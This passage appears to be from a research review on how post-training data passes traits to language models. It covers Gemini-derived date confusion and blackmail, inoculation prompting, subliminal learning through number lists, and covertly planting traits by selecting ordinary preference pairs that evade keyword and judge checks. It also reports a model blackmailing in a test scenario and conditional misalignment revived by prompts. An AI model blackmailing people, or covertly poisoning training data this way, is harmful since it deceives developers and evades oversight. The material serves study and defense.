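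Three other selections covered prompts where a response was a refusal (210), the subset of those from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix (89), and prompts where a response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation (2,327). None changed date confusion more than expected for the number of prompts, but almost all changed the amount of blackmail. Using Gemini's responses on just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts increased it. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that training on many parts of its data passes this inclination on.

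Some of these blackmail results could be due to chance, since the team reports no repeated training runs. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a 2026 study of agents trained on a teacher's action records, reports that one student's rate of destructive actions rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent when one of 1,200 records was removed, and attributes the jump to variation between random seeds.

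### Rival explanations for the failure of filtering

The invented example doesn't explain why Gemini's responses to prompts unrelated to dates would make a model doubt the date. The team started with seven explanations for why traits survive filtering. The table shows how the experiments bear on each one for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Open | No experiment tests it directly |
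| The teacher passes the trait on through unrelated data (subliminal learning) | Weakened | Teacher and student started from different weights |
| SFT brings out a Gemini character learned in pretraining | Weakened | The three traits behave differently |
| The model infers a whole character from the SFT responses | Open | The smooth rise under mixing fits it |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open | Contradicted | The traits depend on who answers the same prompts |
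| Certain prompts distort the model, whoever answers them | Contradicted | The traits depend on who answers the same prompts |
| Pretraining fixes the trait | Contradicted | Olmo's responses remove it |

The case against subliminal learning is weaker than the team suggests. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites experiments in which traits passed between models from different families and survived paraphrasing of the whole dataset. A difference in starting weights between teacher and student is therefore evidence only against the form of subliminal learning that requires shared starting weights.

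Two explanations remain open. The model may have inferred a character from the Gemini responses, which is known as the persona selection hypothesis, or it may have learned date confusion from mild examples that went undetected. The team leans slightly towards the first because date confusion rose smoothly with the number of Gemini responses. But the second predicts the same rise, since more Gemini responses would also contain more mild examples.

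*Imprinting* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by using training data so narrow that it is unlikely to contain mild examples of the trait. Teachers with different attitudes to harmful requests answered science and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364. The researchers kept only questions that every teacher could answer correctly and used one correct response from each teacher. The resulting datasets had identical questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. A few overlooked refusals therefore cannot explain any difference in how students of a harm-accepting teacher and a harm-avoiding teacher treat harmful requests.

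Outsiders cannot easily check the Gemini results. Google has not released Gemini's SFT data, and a reader who wanted to repeat the date test had to ask for the prompts. In a quick trial, that reader found date confusion in two of Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in the Chinese model Qwen3.5-27B, so the problem may be less peculiar to Google's models than the team assumed. The error bars in the comparison of SFT-only and production models account only for variation in the test responses, not for differences between training runs.

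The choice of traits also limits what we can learn about values from the teacher swaps. Date confusion is a factual mistake, and negative emotion is closer to a way of reacting than to a normative judgment. Only blackmail clearly involves a normative judgment, and the team tested it in one artificial scenario. Nobody has yet used post-training diffing to find the source of, for example, a model's stance on immigration or its ranking of competing values.

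### Keeping the responses and changing the prompts

In the Gemini experiments, the team kept the prompts fixed and changed the responses, whereas inoculation prompting changes only the prompts. A developer whose demonstrations show an unwanted trait adds an instruction asking for that trait to each prompt. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model shows less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training. Two groups found this independently and published it under the same name in October 2025.

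Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt instead told the model to use capitals, the trained model answered in Spanish in lower case.

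In a replication with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the result also depended on the prompt at test time. The model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75 percent of the time when "Be concise" was added to a standard system prompt, and 35 percent of the time without it. The model inoculated against capitals answered in lower-case Spanish 96 and 100 percent of the time under the same two prompts.

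The method also works on traits closer to values. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so that it gives hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this side effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, although the model still wrote insecure code. The meaning of the instruction mattered, because a closely matched placebo that described a model writing code, without mentioning errors, gave no protection.

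In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed demonstrations. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed the visible test case by returning its expected answer, without solving the problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every demonstration cheated. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, did much worse. In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2B on dialogues in which the user's answer was always right and the model always agreed. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

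### Why asking for a trait reduces what the model learns

The general solution to SFT does not predict inoculation, because it leaves open what the model does once the instruction is gone. Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of this:

T_after − T_before = k (T_demo − T_instructed).

T_before and T_after are the levels of the trait under ordinary prompts before and after training. T_demo is its level in the demonstrations, and T_instructed is its level in the untrained model when given the instruction. The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

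Suppose 80 percent of the demonstrations contain flattery and the starting model flatters the user 10 percent of the time. If k is 1, ordinary training raises the model's rate to 80 percent. If an instruction already raises the starting model's rate to 70 percent, training with that instruction has a gap of only 10 points to close, so the rate under ordinary prompts rises from 10 to 20 percent. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits and several instructions, k was mostly close to 1.

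According to this explanation, the best inoculation prompts are those that most strongly elicit the trait before training. In four of their five cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how well it worked as inoculation. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 base model, none of the prompts elicited cheating before training, but some still worked as inoculation.

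The model also predicts when inoculation will block traits that the training is meant to teach. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief, and it learned to be playful but learned almost no brevity. When the responses were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also prevented GPT-4.1 mini from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be warm as well, so the instruction elicited both playfulness and empathy and left little of either to learn.

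Bhalla and colleagues describe inoculation and filtering as two ways to remove a concept from the implicit reward. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in about 5 percent of a Llama model's SFT and DPO data, then tried to suppress them during DPO. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread through the whole response, while inoculation worked more consistently. The experiment used labelled preference pairs, so the result may not carry over to SFT, but it is consistent with the failures of filtering in Gemini and Olmo.

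### Later tests of inoculation

Part of the effect of inoculation prompting does not depend on what the instruction asks for. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so both wanted and unwanted traits fade without it. Comparing inoculation prompts with placebo prompts can separate this effect from inoculation itself. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports such a comparison on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation reduced broad misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and instructions that elicited the trait worked better than placebos.

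The loss of wanted traits can be severe. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured this loss on three models, along with leakage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the unwanted trait the model still shows. The table also includes stratified inoculation, which Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues introduced in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). They added other kinds of training prompt, including neutral ones and ones that negate the instruction, instead of giving every example the same instruction.

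| Model | Leakage: no inoculation | Leakage: fixed instruction | Leakage: stratified | Wanted trait: no inoculation | Wanted trait: fixed instruction | Wanted trait: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.285 | 0.137 | 89.7% | 19.3% | 96.2% |
| Gemma | 0.769 | 0.194 | 0.124 | 94.5% | 14.3% | 77.0% |
| OLMo | 0.425 | 0.424 | 0.244 | 49.5% | 25.8% | 48.5% |

Riché and Warncke had proposed rewording the instruction from one example to the next. Doing so restored the wanted trait in Qwen to 71.7 percent, but leakage rose to 0.645.

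Inoculation also requires a model that responds to the instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found inoculation among the weakest methods for traits that no prompt could elicit, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. They replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that already produces the trait, and removed the adapter after training. This suppressed the trait in all three of their hard cases. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, so a model that agrees less often is not necessarily more honest.

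The right prompt can often still bring out the trait. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the test had no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also revived the persona in many cases. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the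 one the training instruction produces. Similarity in wording predicted revival less well.

How much of the trait comes back also depends on the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, repeating the instruction at test time made GPT-4.1 give misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 wrote them itself, the rate was 11.6 percent, and prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned responses when trained on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

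## Traits passed on through data that never mentions them

The Gemini team could find the responses that caused date confusion by searching for ones that mentioned dates. Such a search fails when a student model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

### A preference carried by numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the procedure from Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, which most later studies follow:

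1. Give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every response that refers to the trait.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B with 100,000 lists per teacher, keeping only responses made up entirely of numbers. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat 8 percent of the time, while students of the cat-loving teacher did so 42 percent of the time. The strength of the effect varies a lot between traits. Students of an owl-loving teacher named owls as their favourite in 9 percent of answers, and students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson in 65 percent.

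Students that train on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt do not acquire the preference, so training on number lists is not enough to cause it. Cloud and colleagues shuffled one teacher's numbers across all of its responses, which kept every number but destroyed the order. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). The preference also mostly failed to pass between models that started from different random weights.

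The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, and with more serious traits than a fondness for cats. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite experiments in which student models acquired misaligned behaviour or a different attitude to political figures. The training is plain SFT, so no judge scores the students' outputs.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

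Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem. Suppose a teacher and a student start from identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot point away from the teacher's step. To a first approximation, it therefore cannot make the student worse at what the teacher learned.

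Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write out the core of the argument. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how fast each output changes with each weight, measured at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, and one gradient step to close this gap changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = c JᵀJ Δ_T, with c > 0.

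Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = c ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

If the teacher took its step, Δ_T, to lower some loss L, then Δ_T points against the gradient of L, and the student's step also lowers L or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if L measures fondness for owls and the student sees only numbers.

Suppose there are two weights and one output, with Δ_T = (1, 1) and J = (1, −0.5). The teacher's output has risen by 0.5, so with c = 1 the student moves by (0.5, −0.25). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.25.

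The guarantee depends on both models having the same J. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for the student's answers. There, what the teacher learned is linked to what the student learns by a matrix of the form MMᵀ, which never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees. If the models start from different weights, two unrelated matrices replace M and Mᵀ, and the student may move toward the teacher or away from it.

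The other assumptions are also strong. The teacher takes a single gradient step, both steps are small enough for a linear approximation, and the student matches the teacher's output values instead of text sampled from them. A teacher with a system prompt has not changed its weights at all, so the theorem applies to the cat experiment only by analogy. (Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect with fine-tuned teachers.)

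In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument still holds over many training steps. Their teacher and student were small image classifiers with the same starting weights, each with ten outputs for the ten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it then classified 55.3 percent of real digits correctly.

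At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient for recognising digits, using the same dot product that TracIn adds up. The dot product was positive in 78 percent of steps, but the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, about what guessing would give, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. The student's ability to recognise digits therefore came almost entirely from a tiny bias repeated over many steps.

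The product is guaranteed not to be negative, but it can still be zero. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to classify digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. They then trained students to match the teachers' digit outputs on digit images. Small convolutional networks passed on practically none of the confusion, and a narrow fully connected network passed on about 41 percent of it. So in ordinary networks, a trait can leave little trace in outputs on another task.

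### Which tokens carry the signal

A teacher model that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would continue most number lists identically. Schrodi and colleagues looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, which they call divergence tokens. Excluding these tokens from training mostly stopped the trait from transferring, according to a summary by Amjith and colleagues. Schrodi and colleagues also found that the preference still transferred when they trained only on tokens without links to particular animals. An earlier proposal had explained the transfer by such links, since raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of "087".

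Blank and colleagues studied what the student learns from these tokens. They averaged the changes that the system prompt causes in the teacher's activations to get a direction called a steering vector. Adding this vector to a model without the prompt largely reproduced the prompt's effect, and removing it while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. The student developed a similar vector during training. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait.

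This account also explains why some preferences fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the original model name the animal, and students did not pick up the preference either. However, Tang and colleagues found a simpler predictor in their own models: how strongly the teacher expressed its preference. Once they controlled for this, they could no longer detect a link between the vector's effect and the amount of transfer.

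### Planting a trait by selecting ordinary data

A trait can also enter through data that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an empirical regularity in language models. For a system prompt s, a user prompt p and a response r,

log π(r|p,s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p,r),

where φ and ψ turn text into vectors with roughly 10,000 entries. The effect of a system prompt is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no prompt), and a response agrees with the prompt to the extent that v · ψ(p,r) is positive.

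The formula explains the number experiment. The average of log π(r|p,s) − log π(r|p) over the prompted teacher's responses is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The prompt "You love owls" therefore raises the log-probability of the teacher's numbers on average, and training on enough of them moves the student toward a preference for owls.

It also suggests a way to plant a trait in existing preference pairs. A developer could score each pair by how much the system prompt raises the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, keep the highest-scoring pairs, and train a model on them without the system prompt. If the odds favor the chosen response 2 to 1 without the prompt and 2.2 to 1 with it, the score is log 1.1, or about 0.1.

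The scores can be small because they add up. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model by 0.05 towards the trait and by 1 in a random direction, forwards or backwards, on something unrelated. The unrelated push is twenty times as large in any one pair, but over 10,000 pairs the pushes towards the trait add up to 500, while the unrelated ones mostly cancel and leave a total of around 100. Syla and Li (2026) also conclude in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes on this work, that examples can look harmless one at a time and still carry a strong signal together.

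In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), researchers used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to score a standard dataset of labelled pairs, removed examples directly related to the target trait, and kept the top-scoring tenth. Training on different selections made models bring up a chosen animal in unrelated answers, reply in a language absent from the data, or take on the persona of a despotic ruler. The same selections worked on models with other architectures, which the theory explains by assuming that different models have similar ψ.

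This training still relied on judgments, because the pairs had chosen and rejected labels. But nobody changed a label to plant the trait. The score depends on the order of each pair, not on who set it, so the same selection should work on size-ordered pairs. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to work less well on demonstrations, because they tend to be less varied and often push together towards some other behaviour.

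### Transfer between models that share nothing

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer in an idealised case. The belief that they are also necessary came from failed experiments and later theories. As recently as August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that a student can trace a teacher's outputs back to the teacher's bias only if the two share the same internal structure.

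In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested this belief by separately varying the properties that teacher and student shared. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions that differ in starting weights, in the order of the pretraining data or in the pretraining text itself. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers, and compared these students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

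| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
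| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more such students than chance would produce, so transfer does not require any of these properties to be shared. It is much stronger when they are, however. In Pythia, the median gain is more than 40 times as large for the same model as for models that differ in both weights and data order. In OLMo, changing the pretraining text reduced transfer at least as much as changing the starting weights, which is hard to explain by starting weights alone.

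Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also made the students worse at modelling ordinary text, so a practical training run might show less transfer. But Tang and colleagues also detected transfer after much shorter training, and the OLMo students hardly got worse at modelling ordinary text.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number, which is simpler than earlier work suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies, regardless of the prompt or neighbouring numbers. These lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues' shuffling also kept the frequencies, yet it removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Which features of the data carry the signal therefore seems to depend on the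 model.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, an increasingly common form of post-training in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, some with billions of parameters, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities can reveal the preference directly, even if the text never mentions an animal. Transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the loss in a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. It almost disappeared between a 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher and a 410-million-parameter student.

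A failed transfer is also weak evidence that the data lacks the trait. Teachers from an early Pythia checkpoint passed the bear preference to students from later checkpoints, but teachers from later checkpoints passed almost nothing to students from the early one. Hu and colleagues found number datasets that didn't give a student the preference under the usual training method but did when they trained only its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

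### Related traits and opposite attitudes

A student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 colours, animals or cities to prefer and measured how much each student's probability rose for all 30. A teacher prompted to prefer emerald could raise its student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, a trait from the same group did, such as another colour of similar hue. All the teachers and students shared a base model, so the pattern may differ between unrelated models.

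Even the teacher's attitude may not reach its students. When Amjith and colleagues prompted a teacher to hate cats, its students named a cat as an animal they *loved* in 39 percent of answers, nearly as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. Two of the three students almost never named a cat when asked what they hated. The result was different for crimson, which students of a crimson-hating teacher called their favourite colour only 3 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for students of a crimson-loving teacher.

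A teacher's known opinion therefore doesn't reliably predict the student's. These experiments did not test stances on contested questions, but if the result for cats also held for immigration, a teacher strongly opposed to immigration could make a student raise the subject more often without making the student oppose it.

### Why the teacher's identity matters

Reading the data would not reveal any of these sources. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took datasets that carried hidden preferences, searched them for keywords and asked GPT-4o to judge them. Neither method found anything. Text embeddings are unlikely to help much either, because a list of numbers means the same thing whoever wrote it. Gradient-based scores might detect the signal, but in the digit experiment it was very faint in any single update.

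Developers who want to trace a value need to record which model wrote each response, including its exact version and system prompt. For selected data, they also need to record the selection rule and the model that applied it. Measuring the teacher's own preference can't replace these records. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference through synthetic documents. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on substantially less of the preference.

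A model can still recover the trait from the data. Hu and colleagues show that the teacher's own system prompt makes its responses more probable, on average, than any other system prompt would. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt. It first adjusts a set of numerical vectors, placed where the system prompt would go, to make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to put those vectors into words and builds up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the data most probable.

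SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The best existing method succeeded in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also recovered the prompts used to choose preference pairs with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. It was less reliable when a steering vector had biased the teacher. The theory assumes that the search runs on the model that generated the data, which is another reason to record which model was the teacher.

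### Predicting a hidden trait before training

Wang and colleagues tried to predict the effect of such data without training on it, which is the stricter test of attribution described earlier. They run the untrained model on the dataset and average its activations at the last token of each example. While the model answers a question such as "Who is your favourite leader?", they add this average, multiplied by a constant α, to its activations at every layer. The share of answers that name the target is the prediction. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

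| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the correct direction for three of the four targets but got the size of the change wrong for Reagan. For pandas in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted 23.2 percent, but the trained model reached 63.4 percent. The failure on New York may have little to do with the hidden preference, because training on ordinary data lowered the New York rate even further, to 0.8 percent. The averaged activations evidently did not capture the general effect of training on this kind of data.

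The constant α is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the trained model, they needed the outcome to make the prediction. Their datasets also consisted entirely of biased examples, whereas a real dataset would probably mix biased examples with ordinary data.

The method took about 450 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for training, so a developer could check many possible traits. But someone has to think of each trait first. A developer with no reason to suspect a preference for Reagan would not ask about favourite leaders. SALVE, however, can suggest a trait that nobody had in mind.

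## Sampling temperature and majority voting in models trained on their own answers

A model that writes its own training responses cannot pick up another model's habits from them. Self-play fine-tuning uses these responses as negative examples, whereas other methods train the model to imitate them. Perfectly imitating answers drawn from its exact distribution would leave the model unchanged, but developers rarely draw them that way. They set a temperature, exclude unlikely tokens or reward only the most common answer, and any of these choices can change the values that the next model expresses.

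### What temperature does to a single choice

A language model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i and makes the token's probability pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). Sampling at temperature T means dividing the scores by T first. Since exp(zᵢ/T) is exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, the new probabilities are

p_T(i) = pᵢ^{1/T} / Σⱼ pⱼ^{1/T}.

The odds between any two tokens are then the original odds raised to the power 1/T.

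Suppose a model answers a policy question with a single word, choosing "support" 70 percent of the time and "oppose" 30 percent. The odds of "support" are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 5.44, so 84.5 percent of the sampled answers are "support". A model that learns to match these samples will give that share at a temperature of 1. If it then generates the data for another round at 0.5, the odds rise to 29.6 and the share to 96.7 percent. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds instead, which lowers the share from 70 to 60.4 percent after one round.

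| Temperature | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 84.5% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 52.6% |

The general solution gives another way to see this. Because p^{1/T} = p · exp((1/T − 1) log p), training on samples at temperature T has the same end point as a reward of

r = β(1/T − 1) log p.

At a temperature of 0.5 the reward is β log p, which is highest for the answers the model already gave most often. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, training applies the prior twice, the second time as if it were new evidence.

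Temperature never changes the ranking of the options by probability, as Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Internalize the Temperature*. A test that records only a model's most common answer would therefore show no change in the example, even after three rounds. Averages over many questions can also mislead. Suppose one model supports every policy 70 percent of the time, while another always supports 70 percent of the policies and always opposes the rest. Both average 70 percent support, but sharpening makes the first model support every policy almost every time and leaves the second unchanged.

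The calculation assumes that a trained model reproduces the proportions in its data. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested something close to this by fine-tuning twelve models on numbers drawn from known probability distributions. Fine-tuning reduced the models' error on distributions outside the training data by a median factor of two to four. Some error remained, so real models should follow the table only roughly. At a temperature of 1, the proportions also vary by chance. With 100 sampled answers to a question, the supportive share would typically miss 70 percent by 4 or 5 points, and the next round would start from the wrong share.

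### Why whole responses behave differently

Real answers contain many tokens, and developers normally apply temperature to each token in turn. This differs from raising the probability of a whole response to the power 1/T. For a response y with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the two rules are

- whole response: P(y) ∝ p(y)^{1/T}
- token by token: P(y) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)^{1/T} / Zₜ

where Zₜ is the sum of p(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁)^{1/T} over every token v that could come next. The first rule divides all responses to a prompt by one constant. The second divides by a separate Zₜ at each position, and Zₜ depends on what the response has said so far. At low temperatures Zₜ is close to 1 where a single continuation dominates and much smaller where many are plausible. Dividing by it therefore favours openings that can continue in many ways, compared with the whole-response rule.

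The two rules can push a model's stance in opposite directions. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers to a policy question begin with "Yes" and continue with one of three equally likely arguments, and the other 40 percent are a single stock disclaimer about not taking sides. At a temperature of 0.5, both rules square probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. The token-by-token rule squares the first-word probabilities, giving 0.36 for "Yes" and 0.16 for the disclaimer, so the share of "Yes" answers rises to 69 percent. The whole-response rule squares the probability of each complete answer. The three "Yes" answers have a probability of 0.2 each, so their squares total 0.12, against 0.16 for the disclaimer. The "Yes" share falls to 43 percent because it is split among three answers, while the disclaimer always has the same wording. After a second round of training, the "Yes" share is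 84 percent under the first rule and 16 percent under the second.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two rules on reasoning problems. A student trained on samples from the whole-response rule was more accurate than the original model, whichever way the original model generated its answers. In one example, the token-by-token rule led the model to cite irrelevant facts and finish with an invented formula. The comparison measures correctness, so it doesn't show which rule affects stances more.

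Developers also often exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a model starts 96 percent of its answers with "Yes" and 4 percent with "No", sampling with p = 0.95 leaves no answer that starts with "No". A round at a temperature of 2 would ideally undo a round at 0.5, since the exponents multiply to 1, but no temperature can bring back an answer that is missing from the data. The model may still give that answer occasionally because training is imperfect.

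### What the temperature experiments measured

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that temperatures combine in this way. The researchers had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned them on the results without checking whether any solution worked. The share of test problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. The researchers then varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2 when generating the training data and from 0.6 to 1.5 in testing. When they did not exclude unlikely tokens, the product of the two temperatures accounted for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy, with the best results at a product near 1.2. The formula predicts this dependence on the product because the two exponents multiply.

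Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, only one token is right and the unlikely alternatives are errors. At others, such as the choice of algorithm, several continuations are reasonable. Training on truncated samples removed the errors while keeping much of the variety. A contested question is more like the choice of algorithm, since a less common stance isn't an error. A setting that removes errors from code could therefore also remove legitimate minority answers to contested questions, but the researchers did not test for this.

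Temperature also matters when another model is the teacher. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 50,000 mathematical solutions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The student scored 71.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, when the solutions were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and 76.1 percent when they were sampled at 1.0, although the more varied data was harder to fit. Training first on the 0.6 samples and then on the 1.0 samples gave 81.3 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for the same total number of samples all at 1.0. With a Qwen teacher, the 1.0 samples did slightly worse than the 0.6 samples on this test (70.2 against 71.3 percent).

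Yang and colleagues took models whose outputs had become too uniform during reinforcement learning, trained each one to match its own next-token probabilities at a temperature of 1.2, and then continued the reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 36.6 percent with this step, 34.3 percent without it, and 35.9 percent when they raised only the sampling temperature. The ten most likely tokens at each position hardly changed, as the temperature formula implies. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 2.5 and counted how many different programming problems a model solved.

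None of these experiments measured stances, refusals, rankings of values or any other expressed value. The claim that self-training at a low temperature strengthens a model's existing leanings is a prediction from the formula, and the experiments that support the formula are about code and mathematics. A researcher could test this inexpensively by having one model answer the 550 questions from *Value Drifts* at several temperatures, training a copy on each set of answers, and measuring the stances again on different questions about the same topics.

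### Bias over repeated rounds

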